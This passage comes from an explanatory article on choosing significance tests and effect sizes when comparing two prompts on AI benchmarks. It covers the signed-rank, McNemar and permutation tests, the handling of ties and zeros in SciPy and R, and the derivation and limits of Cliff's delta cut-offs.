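| Permutation test of the mean | p = 0.50, mean gain −1.1 |
| Bootstrap of the mean | 95% interval from −4.25 to +1 |

None of the three methods based on the mean can show from 20 items which prompt has the higher average. B's average depends almost entirely on how often the large losses occur, and two cases are too few to estimate that. A researcher who needs to know which average is higher should run more items or find out what went wrong with those two.

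Flipping signs in the permutation test is only justified if the differences are symmetric under the null hypothesis, although Parapar and colleagues describe the test as free of mathematical assumptions. Skewed differences affect it less than they affect the signed-rank test because it uses the mean. When the true mean gain is zero, the means computed after flipping signs have nearly the same spread in large samples as real sample means would.

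Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared the t-test and the permutation, bootstrap, sign and signed-rank tests using more than 500 million p-values from simulated search-engine scores, with 25, 50 or 100 queries. The t-test and the permutation test behaved almost identically and kept their false positive rates at the expected level. The bootstrap produced p-values that were too small, although larger samples reduced the bias. They recommended against using the bootstrap, sign and signed-rank tests to compare search engines. They preferred the t-test because it is simpler, but noted that the permutation test also works for statistics other than the mean.

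The drawback of the permutation test is its computing time, but this is now minor. Urbano and colleagues calculate that it takes about 190,000 random repetitions to estimate a one-sided p-value of 0.05 to within about 1% of its value.

### How much power the ranks give up

If the differences are symmetric, the signed-rank test loses very little power compared with the t-test. Relative efficiency measures this loss by comparing how many items two tests need to have the same power when the sample is large and the real gain is small. Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, calculated an efficiency of 3/π, or about 0.955, for the unpaired rank test on normal data. The signed-rank test has the same efficiency, so a t-test on 955 items is about as powerful as a signed-rank test on 1,000.

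Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound also holds for a single symmetric distribution, the case that applies to paired differences. The efficiency has no upper limit. It is 1.5 for a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, so the t-test needs 1.5 times as many items there. The sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 0.637 on normal data but 2 on double-exponential data.

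Statisticians often recommend the signed-rank test as a default because, as these results show, it can lose only a little power and may gain a lot. But the results assume that a prompt adds the same number of points to every item, with symmetric noise around that gain, so they don't cover a prompt that helps on most items and fails badly on a few.

### Simulations with benchmark-like scores

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested these methods on data made to resemble AI evaluations. The work supports evalstats, a free Python package that automatically chooses a statistical method for small evaluations, mainly those with fewer than 100 items.

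Arawjo simulated scores with 14 distribution shapes for continuous scores between 0 and 1 and 13 for grades from 1 to 5. Some shapes were smooth and even. Others had scores piled up at one end, two separate peaks, or a large block of zeros such as refusals would cause. For each shape, Arawjo varied how closely the two sets of scores agreed from item to item, in seven steps from almost not at all to almost perfectly. The true gain was set to zero to measure false positives, and to 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations to measure power. The simulation ran 300 times for each combination, and the reported sample sizes range from 20 to 100 items.

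| Test | False positives, continuous | Power, continuous | False positives, grades 1–5 | Power, grades 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 0.048 | 0.537 | 0.041 | 0.472 |
| Paired t-test | 0.049 | 0.542 | 0.047 | 0.492 |
| Permutation | 0.048 | 0.541 | 0.027 | 0.432 |
| Sign | 0.032 | 0.439 | 0.025 | 0.408 |
| Bootstrap | 0.066 | 0.581 | 0.057 | 0.515 |

The bootstrap has the highest power, but it rejects too often when there is no gain. On continuous scores, its false positive rate fell from 0.070 with 20 items to 0.055 with 100. The sign test has few false positives, but its power on continuous scores is about 10 percentage points lower than that of the signed-rank test.

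Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for both kinds of score, though he says there is "not a clear standout". He prefers it because it is slightly more cautious than the t-test in small samples, it makes no parametric assumptions, and researchers in many fields already know it. For right-or-wrong scores, he recommends a version of McNemar's test.

The signed-rank test and the t-test differ very little in performance. With 20 items, the signed-rank test had a false positive rate of 0.048 on continuous scores and 0.045 on grades, and the t-test had a rate of 0.049 on both. The t-test's power was higher by half a percentage point on continuous scores and 2 points on grades. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results with continuous scores. On those samples, the t-test had a power of 0.729, compared with 0.696 for the signed-rank test, and their false positive rates were almost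 equal. On these numbers alone, the t-test is at least as good a choice.

The second reason also needs qualifying. A test with no parametric assumptions can still assume symmetry, and these simulations could not show what happens when symmetry fails. When the true gain was zero, both sets of simulated scores followed the same distribution. For the real data, Arawjo created a case with no gain by randomly swapping the two scores on each item, which makes the differences symmetric. The false positive rates near 5% therefore show that the signed-rank test works when the prompts are exchangeable, and they do not contradict Urbano's results for skewed differences with a mean of zero.

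The evalstats package reports the difference in means and its confidence interval next to a p-value, which by default comes from the signed-rank test. With data like the 20 items above, the mean difference could favour A while the p-value is small because of B's many small wins. Users who want to make a claim about the mean can avoid this mismatch by using the paired t-test or the permutation test.

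## What happens when answers are only right or wrong, or many scores are equal?

The signed-rank test gives every item its own rank only if no paired difference is zero and no two differences have the same absolute value. Benchmark scores rarely meet this condition. On a rubric from 1 to 5, many items get the same grade under both prompts, so their difference is zero, and most other differences are +1 or −1. Any program that runs the test therefore needs a rule for zeros and a rule for ties, and the choice of rules can change whether a result is significant.

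### Two rules for differences of zero

A difference of zero has no sign, so it can't count towards W+ or W−. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not deal with zeros, but he later recommended dropping them and ranking the rest. The statistician John Pratt showed in 1959 that this rule can lead to a paradox. His example has 13 values, which here can stand for paired differences (B − A):

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

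Without the zero, the single loss has rank 12, so W− is 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns for 12 ranks, 70 have a W− of 12 or less, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0171 in favour of prompt B. If a stricter grader took half a point off every score for prompt B, the zero would become −0.5 and take rank 1, and all the other ranks would go up by one. W− would then be 1 + 13 = 14. Of the 8,192 patterns for 13 ranks, 109 have a W− of 14 or less, so the p-value would fall to 0.0133, which is stronger evidence for B even though its score dropped on every item.

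Pratt's rule ranks the zeros along with the other differences, then leaves the zeros' ranks out of both sums. In his example, the zero takes rank 1, the other differences take ranks 2 to 13, and W− is 13. This gives p = 49/4,096 = 0.0120. Taking half a point off B's scores raises the p-value to 0.0133, so the paradox disappears.

Pratt's rule also reduces the influence of the larger differences when there are many zeros. In the earlier eight-item case, the only loss was the largest difference, and the p-value was 0.195 from the signed-rank test and 0.070 from the sign test. If the benchmark had six more items on which the prompts scored the same, dropping the zeros would leave the signed-rank p-value at 0.195. Under Pratt's rule, the eight differences would have ranks 7 to 14 instead of 1 to 8, so the largest would count only twice as much as the smallest. The p-value would fall to 0.070,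 the same as for the sign test.

Pratt's rule gives the smaller p-value in both of these examples, although SciPy's documentation calls it "more conservative". W. J. Conover, who wrote a standard textbook on these methods, found that Pratt's rule detects real differences more easily in some cases, and dropping the zeros does in others.

### Average ranks for ties

Tied differences usually share their average rank, as the 18 one-point gains did in the 20-item example. The sum of all the ranks stays the same, and so does the mean of W+ under the null hypothesis, but the variance goes down. Replacing t consecutive ranks with their average lowers the sum of the squared ranks by (t³ − t)/12. The variance is a quarter of that sum, so each group of t tied differences lowers it by

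(t³ − t)/48

The tie correction has little effect when the tied groups are small, but it grows quickly with group size because it depends on t³. If all the differences in a large sample are tied, it removes a quarter of the variance.

Printed tables of W+ assume the ranks 1 to n, so they no longer apply. A program can still compute an exact p-value by counting the sign patterns for the ranks that occur. It can double the ranks, so that averages such as 2.5 become whole numbers, and then use the same kind of recursion as before, shifting the counts by each doubled rank in turn.

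When tied differences get average ranks, rounding the scores can make the evidence look stronger, as Pratt also pointed out. Suppose the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. With average ranks, 14 of the 128 sign patterns are at least as favourable to B as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.109. If a finer scale had separated the four smallest gains, in any order, the count would be 19 and the p-value 0.148.

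Rounding error can also hide ties. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.6 comes out slightly below 0.1 and 0.4 − 0.3 slightly above it, so two equal gains get different ranks. SciPy gives an example with four pairs where this error changes a one-sided p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625, and it recommends rounding the differences before the test. R now compares the differences to seven significant digits by default when checking for ties, and it has added a similar check for values that are almost zero (R Project, 2026). The problem is especially likely when researchers score answers between 0 and 1 or average several runs per item.

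### What SciPy and R do by default

SciPy and R have both changed their rules. An early version of SciPy used the normal approximation for every sample, and a later one computed exact p-values for up to 25 pairs without ties. According to an older R Project help page, R computed exact p-values for samples of fewer than 50 values without ties. The current help page, the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026), describes exact p-values for tied data as well, and a two-step move to Pratt's rule.

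| Version | Zeros | p-value without ties | p-value with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy, early | dropped | normal approximation | normal approximation |
| SciPy, later | dropped | exact up to 25 pairs | normal approximation |
| SciPy, current | dropped | exact up to 50 pairs | all sign patterns up to 13 pairs, then normal approximation |
| R before 4.6.0 | dropped | exact below 50 values | normal approximation |
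| R 4.6.0 | Pratt's rule for exact p-values, otherwise dropped | exact below 50 values | exact below 50 values |
| R 4.7.0 | Pratt's rule | exact below 50 values | exact below 50 values |

The change in R can determine whether a result is significant. Suppose a judge grades 60 answers from 1 to 5. Under prompt B, 42 answers keep their grade, 14 rise by one grade and four fall by two. Dropping the zeros gives the gains an average rank of 7.5 and the losses 16.5, so W+ is 105 and W− is 66. The normal approximation gives p = 0.37 in SciPy and 0.38 in R, which also applies a continuity correction by default. Under Pratt's rule, the average ranks are 49.5 and 58.5, W+ is 693 and W− is 234, and p is about 0.04. The same script run on the same grades would find a significant difference in R 4.7.0 but not in R 4.6.0.

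Other programs may also differ. PSI AIMS's *Wilcoxon signed-rank test in R, SAS and StatXact* compares three programs common in medical research and finds that only R and StatXact give matching signed-rank p-values. A paper that reports "Wilcoxon, p = 0.04" on rubric grades should therefore also name the program, its version and the rule for zeros.

### With right-or-wrong scores, only two counts matter

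With right-or-wrong scores, the paired difference is zero when both prompts get an item right or both get it wrong. The other items are discordant pairs, with a difference of +1 or −1. Let b be the number of items that only B gets right, c the number that only A gets right, and m = b + c the number of discordant pairs.

All m non-zero differences have the same size, so they all get the same rank, (m + 1)/2. W+ is then b(m + 1)/2, which depends on nothing but b and c. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value, when b and c differ, is twice the probability of getting no more than the smaller count in m tosses:

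p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m, where k is the smaller of b and c

On right-or-wrong scores, the exact signed-rank test is the same as the sign test and the exact form of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The rule for zeros makes no difference here, because the non-zero differences still share a single rank under Pratt's rule.

The symmetry assumption also stops being a problem when answers are only right or wrong. Each difference is +1, 0 or −1, so if the mean difference is zero, gains and losses are equally common and the distribution is symmetric. The signed-rank test cannot come out in favour of the prompt with the lower mean score, as it can with finer scores.

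The p-value does not depend on how many items the prompts tied on. If B gets 18 items right that A got wrong, and gets 7 wrong that A got right, the exact p-value is the same whether the benchmark has 200 items or 2,000. But accuracy rises by 5.5 percentage points with 200 items and by 0.55 with 2,000, so readers need the total number of items to judge the size of the effect.

### Eighteen fixes and seven breaks

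Suppose that the benchmark has 200 questions and the results are as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 120 | 7 |
| A wrong | 18 | 55 |

Prompt A gets 127 questions right (63.5%) and prompt B gets 138 (69%). There are 25 discordant pairs, 7 where only A is right and 18 where only B is right. The probability of seven or fewer heads in 25 fair coin tosses is 0.0216, so the exact two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.043.

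The exact test is conservative because its p-value moves in large steps. With 25 discordant pairs, a split of 18 to 7 gives a p-value of 0.043, and the next split, 17 to 8, gives 0.108. A researcher who rejects below 0.05 will have a false positive rate of 4.3% when there are 25 discordant pairs, and only 2.3% when there are 24. The mid-p version of McNemar's test is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the split of 18 to 7, it lowers the p-value from 0.043 to 0.029.

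The normal approximation gives another answer. With the correction for ties, the signed-rank z simplifies to

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

which is 11/5 = 2.2 in this example, for a p-value of 0.028. Squaring this z gives McNemar's original chi-squared statistic. Without the correction for ties, the variance is too large, z falls to 1.92 and p rises to 0.054.

R applies the usual continuity correction of 0.5, which is half a step when W+ changes in steps of 1. Here every discordant pair has rank 13, so W+ changes in steps of 13 and half a step is 6.5. A correction of 6.5 gives z = 2 and p = 0.046, close to the exact value, while a correction of 0.5 gives p = 0.029, almost the same as with no correction.

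The table shows these p-values next to the ones for a benchmark run in which B fixes one question fewer.

| Calculation | 18 fixes, 7 breaks | 17 fixes, 7 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| McNemar mid-p | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Normal approximation, corrected for ties | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| The same, moved half a step | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| Normal approximation, not corrected for ties | 0.054 | 0.074 |

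In the first column, only the version without the tie correction gives a p-value above 0.05. SciPy makes this correction in its normal approximation, but according to its documentation, the "exact" setting is not exact when there are ties or zeros. The exact probabilities for 25 unequal ranks would give p = 0.055, so a user who chooses that setting out of caution could miss a result that is significant under the true exact test.

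In the second column, SciPy's default signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.041 and the exact McNemar test gives 0.064. Both are respectable methods, and they would give the same p-value if the signed-rank test were also calculated exactly. The HellaSwag comparison is a real case of this disagreement, with one p-value below 0.05 and the other above it.

### How the versions perform on small benchmarks

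Arawjo's simulations of small evaluations also covered right-or-wrong scores, with pass rates from 2% to 98%.

| Test | False positives | Worst case | With 20 items | With 100 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.284 |
| McNemar mid-p | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.332 |
| Signed-rank | 0.027 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.354 |
| Paired t-test | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.369 |

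The sign test and the permutation test gave results identical to those of the exact McNemar test, as they should when answers are only right or wrong. On small samples from real benchmarks, the order of the tests by power was the same, with 0.290 for exact McNemar, 0.335 for mid-p McNemar and 0.345 for the signed-rank test.

The average false positive rates are all well below 5%, mainly because small benchmarks produce few discordant pairs, especially when both prompts get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant pairs. Mid-p requires only five, which give a p-value of 0.031 if they all favor the same prompt. The normal approximation requires only four, since z is then 4/√4 = 2 and p is 0.046 if all four favor the same prompt.

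These thresholds may explain why the signed-rank test had more power than McNemar's test in the simulations. With exact p-values, the signed-rank test would have given the same results as the sign test. Its results were instead closer to those of the paired t-test, and these two tests had the same false positive rates at every sample size. The simulations probably used a normal approximation for the signed-rank test, as SciPy does by default when there are ties and more than 13 pairs. If so, the extra power comes from the approximation rather than from ranking.

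The approximation produces too many false positives when few answers change. If two equally good prompts disagree on exactly four items, all four will favor the same prompt one time in eight, and the approximation will give a significant result every time that happens. The average false positive rate doesn't show this problem, because on many small benchmarks the prompts disagree on fewer than four items, and then no test can reject the null hypothesis.

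Arawjo calls the signed-rank test "admissible and slightly more powerful" on these data but still recommends mid-p, for two practical reasons. The first is that mid-p agrees more often with the confidence interval that his evalstats package prints, which uses a method by Bonett and Price. The signed-rank test disagrees with this interval about significance roughly three times as often as mid-p does. The method adds one fix and one break to the data before computing the interval. With four fixes and no breaks on 200 questions, the interval runs from about −0.4 to +4.3 percentage points. It includes zero, which agrees with the mid-p value of 0.063 but not with the signed-rank p-value of 0.046. With 18 fixes and 7 breaks, the interval runs from 0.5 to 10.4 points, and all three methods agree that the difference is significant.

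His second reason is that readers may object to a signed-rank test on right-or-wrong scores because it is not meant for such scores. This is mostly a matter of labelling, since the calculation reduces to a form of McNemar's test. But the label can mislead readers who assume that "Wilcoxon" means the test took the sizes of the gains into account, because gains on right-or-wrong scores do not differ in size.

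The choice between versions of McNemar's test matters less on larger benchmarks. Kotawala simulated right-or-wrong scores on 500 items, and every version had a false positive rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the real differences were set so that the standard formula predicts a power of 0.80, the median power was 0.76 for the exact test and 0.79 for both mid-p and the chi-squared version. Among the seven closest pairs of models on the leaderboard he studied, the tests disagreed only on the HellaSwag pair.

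A researcher can avoid much of the trouble by choosing mid-p or the exact test before seeing the scores, and by reporting the numbers of fixes, breaks and total items. A reader can work out the gain and every p-value in this example from "18 fixed, 7 broken, out of 200". The accuracies alone, 63.5% and 69%, are not enough to work out the p-values, because they could also come from 11 fixes and no breaks (exact p = 0.001) or from 60 fixes and 49 breaks (p = 0.34).

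## What does Cliff's delta measure, and what do "small" and "large" mean?

A p-value of 0.043 for 18 fixes and 7 breaks doesn't show how large the gain is, so many researchers also report Cliff's delta. The psychologist Norman Cliff wanted a statistic for questions about order, such as whether scores in one group tend to be higher than scores in another. Delta therefore takes into account only which of any two scores is higher.

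### Counting wins across all comparisons

To compute delta, a researcher compares every score under prompt B with every score under prompt A, whichever items they came from. Each comparison is a win for B, a loss or a tie. Delta is the share of wins minus the share of losses:

δ = P(B > A) − P(B < A)

It is +1 when every score under B is higher than every score under A, and −1 in the opposite case.

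*Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure* (Meissel and Yao, 2024) works through a small example with two groups of scores. If we treat the scores as rubric grades, prompt A gets 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and prompt B gets 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The "dominance matrix" lists all 30 comparisons between an A grade and a B grade, with +1 if B's is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they tie.

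| | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| A: 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.80 |
| A: 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.80 |
| A: 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| A: 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| A: 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Column average | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

B has 17 wins, 5 losses and 8 ties, so delta is (17 − 5)/30 = 0.40. Subtracting in the other order gives −0.40, so a paper has to state which prompt a positive value favours.

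The delta of 0.40 in this example is the 57% of comparisons that B wins minus the 17% it loses, not the share that B wins. Another pair of prompts could have the same delta with 40% wins, no losses and 60% ties. Reporting the shares of wins, losses and ties takes one line and removes the ambiguity.

The same counts give the U statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which is the standard rank test for two independent groups and a different test from the signed-rank test. U is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, here 17 + 4 = 21. Dividing it by the number of comparisons gives 21/30 = 0.70, a measure known as A. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, developed A from an earlier measure, the probability that a random score from one population is higher than a random score from another. Their version counts a tie as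 half a win. If someone draws one grade from each prompt and tosses a coin to settle ties, B comes out ahead 70% of the time. Delta is the same quantity on a different scale:

δ = 2A − 1

*Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) shows that both are special cases of Somers' D, an older correlation measure. Delta is also called the rank-biserial correlation, which can cause mistakes. The R function *rank_biserial* computes delta for two independent groups, but for paired data it returns the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, a different number.

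### An interval for two independent groups

The 30 comparisons are not 30 independent observations, because each grade under A takes part in five of them and each grade under B in six. If one of A's grades happens to be unusually low, all five of its comparisons shift towards B together. Cliff's estimate of the variance allows for this by measuring how much the row averages r and the column averages c spread around delta. With x for the entries of the matrix, it is:

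s² = [n_B² Σ(r − δ)² + n_A² Σ(c − δ)² − ΣΣ(x − δ)²] / [n_A n_B (n_A − 1)(n_B − 1)]

For the example, that is (25 × 1.76 + 36 × 0.922 − 17.2)/600 = 0.10, so the standard error s is 0.32. Treating the comparisons as independent would give about 0.14, less than half as much. (This version of the formula follows the documentation of *orddom*, an R package. Cliff's own later papers print n_A and n_B the other way round, which matters only if the groups differ in size.)

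The usual 95% interval, delta plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −0.22 to 1.02, although delta can't exceed 1. Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, explain that the variance of delta shrinks as the true value approaches 1 or −1, since nearly all comparisons then have the same result. A symmetric interval ignores this. They recommend an asymmetric one, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval in large samples:

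[δ(1 − δ²) ± z s √((1 − δ²)² + z²s²)] / (1 − δ² + z²s²)

In the example, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.80. With so few grades, a delta of 0.40 is compatible with B being anything from somewhat worse to far better. Feng and Cliff (2009), in *JMASM29*, give a larger example with 25 people in each group, where delta is 0.389 and the asymmetric interval runs from 0.063 to 0.640. Both ends are closer to zero than those of the symmetric interval, which would run from about 0.09 to 0.69.

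If B wins every comparison, the estimated variance is zero. The symmetric interval then shrinks to a single point, and the asymmetric formula becomes 0/0. For this case, Feng and Cliff set the upper limit to 1 and calculate the lower limit from delta's largest possible variance. The lower limit is then (n − z²)/(n + z²), where n is the size of the smaller group. With ten scores per prompt, it is 0.44.

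They tested the asymmetric interval on simulated groups of 10 and 30 scores from normal, skewed and bounded distributions, with 2,000 repetitions for each setting. Its false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, and was often well below it when a group had only 10 scores. The symmetric interval produced too many false positives in small groups. A t-test that allows for unequal variances had slightly more power in small samples and about the same power with 30 scores per group. The simulated groups were independent of each other, unlike the scores from two prompts run on the same items.

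### The size of each win does not count

Delta depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves that order. Feng and Cliff list this among its advantages. This makes delta suitable for rubric grades whose steps may be unequal, since renumbering the top grade can reverse the result of a signed-rank test but doesn't change delta.

Cliff's delta counts a win by 1 point as much as a win by 50. Suppose prompt A scores 60 on each of ten items, while prompt B scores 61 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. B wins 90% of the comparisons and loses 10%, so delta is 0.80 in its favour, although its mean is only 54.9. This is a drawback for anyone who cares about the mean score, although Meissel and Yao write that non-parametric effect sizes have no drawbacks apart from being harder to calculate.

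Delta can also fail to rank three or more prompts. Suppose prompts A, B and C each answer three items, with scores of 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. Each prompt has a mean score of 5. A beats B in five of the nine comparisons, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. The winner of each pair has a delta of 0.11, but no prompt beats both of the others.

### With right-or-wrong scores, delta is the difference in accuracy

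If prompt A gets a share p_A of the items right and prompt B a share p_B, then B wins a comparison when its answer is right and A's is wrong. The share of wins is p_B(1 − p_A) and the share of losses is p_A(1 − p_B). Subtracting one from the other removes the product p_A p_B:

δ = p_B(1 − p_A) − p_A(1 − p_B) = p_B − p_A

In the 200-question example, A got 127 questions right and B got 138. Of the 40,000 comparisons, B wins 138 × 73 = 10,074 and loses 62 × 127 = 7,874, so delta is 2,200/40,000 = 0.055. This equals the gain in accuracy, 5.5 percentage points.

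Cliff's delta therefore adds nothing to a results table that already gives both accuracies. "A gain of 5.5 percentage points" is also easier to understand than "δ = 0.055". The orddom documentation also suggests reporting 1/δ, known in medicine as the number needed to treat. Here it is about 18, so switching to prompt B yields about one more right answer for every 18 questions.

### Is delta a percentage of non-overlap?

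Many guides describe delta as the degree to which two distributions do not overlap. Meissel and Yao interpret their delta of 0.40 as 40% non-overlap, and according to the orddom documentation, a delta of zero means the distributions overlap completely.

Delta can be 0 even when the two sets of scores have no value in common. Suppose one prompt scores 5 and 5 on two items and the other scores 0 and 10. Each 5 is higher than the 0 and lower than the 10, so two of the four comparisons favor each prompt, and delta is 0. The same could happen on a rubric if prompt A's answers were all mediocre and got a 3, while half of prompt B's got a 1 and the other half a 5, although users would immediately notice the difference between these prompts.

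Interpreting delta as the proportion of non-overlap also fails on Meissel and Yao's own data. Grade 2 makes up a third of the first group and a fifth of the second, so the two distributions overlap by a fifth at that grade. They overlap by a third at grade 3 and a sixth at grade 4, for a total of 70%. The non-overlapping part of each distribution is therefore 30%, but delta is 0.40.

Distributions with a delta of 1 or −1 do not overlap, and identical distributions have a delta of 0. On right-or-wrong scores, the non-overlapping fraction of each distribution equals the absolute value of delta, because both equal the absolute difference in accuracy. On other scales the two usually differ, so delta is better read as a difference between two probabilities than as a measure of non-overlap.

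### Where 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 come from

Papers often also label delta by its absolute value, as "negligible" below 0.147, "small" from there to 0.33, "medium" up to 0.474 and "large" beyond that. These labels appear in the output of effsize, a popular R package. In the package's documentation, *cliff.delta*, Torchiano credits the cut-offs to a 2006 paper by Romano, Kromrey and colleagues. Metsämuuronen found a steady rise in publications that mention delta and A, and suggests that packages like effsize may help explain why more researchers now report them.

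Romano and colleagues wanted a counterpart to the labels for Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To translate these values into delta, they used non-overlap as a bridge. Two normal curves with equal spread, d standard deviations apart, cross halfway between their centers. The share of each curve on its own side of the crossing is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Cohen's index U1 is the share of the total area under the two curves that only one of them covers:

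U1 = (2Φ(d/2) − 1)/Φ(d/2)

For d = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this formula gives 0.148, 0.330 and 0.474, which are the familiar cut-offs apart from a rounding difference in the first. Rogmann's function *cohd2delta* uses the same formula to convert Cohen's d to Cliff's delta.

But U1 is not delta, even for normal curves. If scores under both prompts are normal with equal spread, the difference between a random score from B and a random score from A is also normal. Its mean is d and its standard deviation is √2, in units of the original standard deviation. It is positive with probability Φ(d/√2), a formula that easystats' *diff to cles* also gives. Since there are no ties:

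δ = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1

| Cohen's d | Part of each curve outside the other | U1 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ("small") | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 ("medium") | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 ("large") | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The usual cut-offs for delta are therefore too high for their intended purpose. Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs for A do not have this problem. Fiel Peres's *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives them as 0.56 for small, 0.64 for medium and 0.71 for large, which correspond to deltas of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. It also mentions a third set, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which Tomczak and Tomczak borrowed from Cohen's labels for correlations.

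As a result, the label can depend on which reference a paper cites. In a comparison of blood glucose in sedentary and active people, Fiel Peres describes a delta of 0.30 as medium, but the effsize package would label it small. A delta of 0.45 is medium in effsize and large by Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs.

The faulty formula linking Cliff's delta to Cohen's d affects conversions as well as labels. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings of pupils at two schools and find a delta of 0.12. The faulty formula converts this to a d of 0.16, while the d computed directly from the ratings is 0.31. They attribute the whole gap to bias in Cohen's d when the data are not normal. But the correct formula for normal distributions converts 0.12 to 0.21, so the faulty formula accounts for about a third of the gap.

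### Can any fixed set of labels be right?

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the labels would still be Cohen's, which he intended for behavioural research. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, notes that Cohen described words like "small" and "large" as relative to the discipline, the methods and the purpose of the research. A post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, states that Cohen's way of interpreting effect sizes no longer makes sense for non-parametric data, and recommends reporting the probability that a score from one group is higher than a score from the other.

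Fiel Peres calls the labels heuristics and gives an example of a "large" effect with little practical value. If fasting glucose has a standard deviation of 0.25 mmol/L, a difference of 0.2 mmol/L between two groups gives a Cohen's d of 0.8, but doctors would often consider it negligible. Standardized effect sizes depend on how much the scores vary, so a trivial difference can count as "large" when variation is low.

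Meissel and Yao claim less for the labels than their use in papers would suggest. They include the labels because they are common and because the link to Cohen's d lets researchers relate delta to a familiar scale. But they call them "only conventional rules of thumb" and recommend interpreting effects in light of earlier research in the same field where possible. It is reasonable to use a label as a rough first guide for these reasons, but they don't justify treating 0.147 as a boundary between effects that matter and effects that don't.

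The later history of the cut-offs supports this advice. Romano and colleagues wrote their paper about the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), which lets US colleges compare their students' answers with those at similar institutions. NSSE found that the vast majority of differences between institutions were "trivial" or "small" by Cohen's labels, so the labels were little use for telling institutions apart. NSSE (2019) describes a study that used results from 984 institutions to simulate how large such differences typically are. NSSE's *stats guide* now calls a Cohen's d above 0.1 small, above 0.3 medium and above 0.5 large.

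For normal scores, these correspond to deltas of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.28. A delta of 0.30 would therefore count as large in the survey that inspired the usual cut-offs, but software that still applies those cut-offs would label it small.

Researchers could do the same for prompts by collecting the gains from many prompt changes and comparing a new gain with them. This would show how unusual the new gain is, but not whether it is useful. If most prompt changes achieve almost nothing, an unusually large gain may still be too small to be worth paying for. Published gains would also be a poor sample, because people are more likely to publish large ones.

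### Accuracy gains below 14.7 points

When answers are scored right or wrong, delta is the difference in accuracy, so under the usual labels any gain below 14.7 percentage points is "negligible". If prompt B raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, delta is 0.14, which counts as "negligible" even though wrong answers fall from 20 to 6 in every 100.

The starting accuracy limits which labels are possible. If prompt A already gets more than 85.3% of the items right, even a perfect prompt B would have an effect labeled negligible. On a benchmark where models score about 90%, this would be true of every possible improvement. The effect can be labeled large only if prompt A gets no more than 52.6% right.

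Vargha and Delaney's lower cut-offs reduce the problem, but a gain would still need to reach 11 points to count as small. Any cut-offs derived from normal curves will fit right-or-wrong scores badly, because these scores have many ties, which pull delta towards zero. For example, the gain from 80% to 94% has a Cohen's d of 0.43 when computed directly from the scores, close to the 0.5 that Cohen called medium. For normal scores, a d of 0.43 would correspond to a delta of about 0.24, but the delta here is only 0.14.

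### Choosing the smallest gain that matters

Researchers can decide before running the comparison how large a gain would change their choice of prompt, instead of borrowing labels such as "small" and "large". For right-or-wrong scores, they may be able to calculate this from costs. Suppose prompt B costs an extra 0.2 cents per answer and correcting a wrong answer costs 10 cents. B then pays for itself if it prevents at least one error in 50 answers, so the smallest gain that matters is 2 percentage points.

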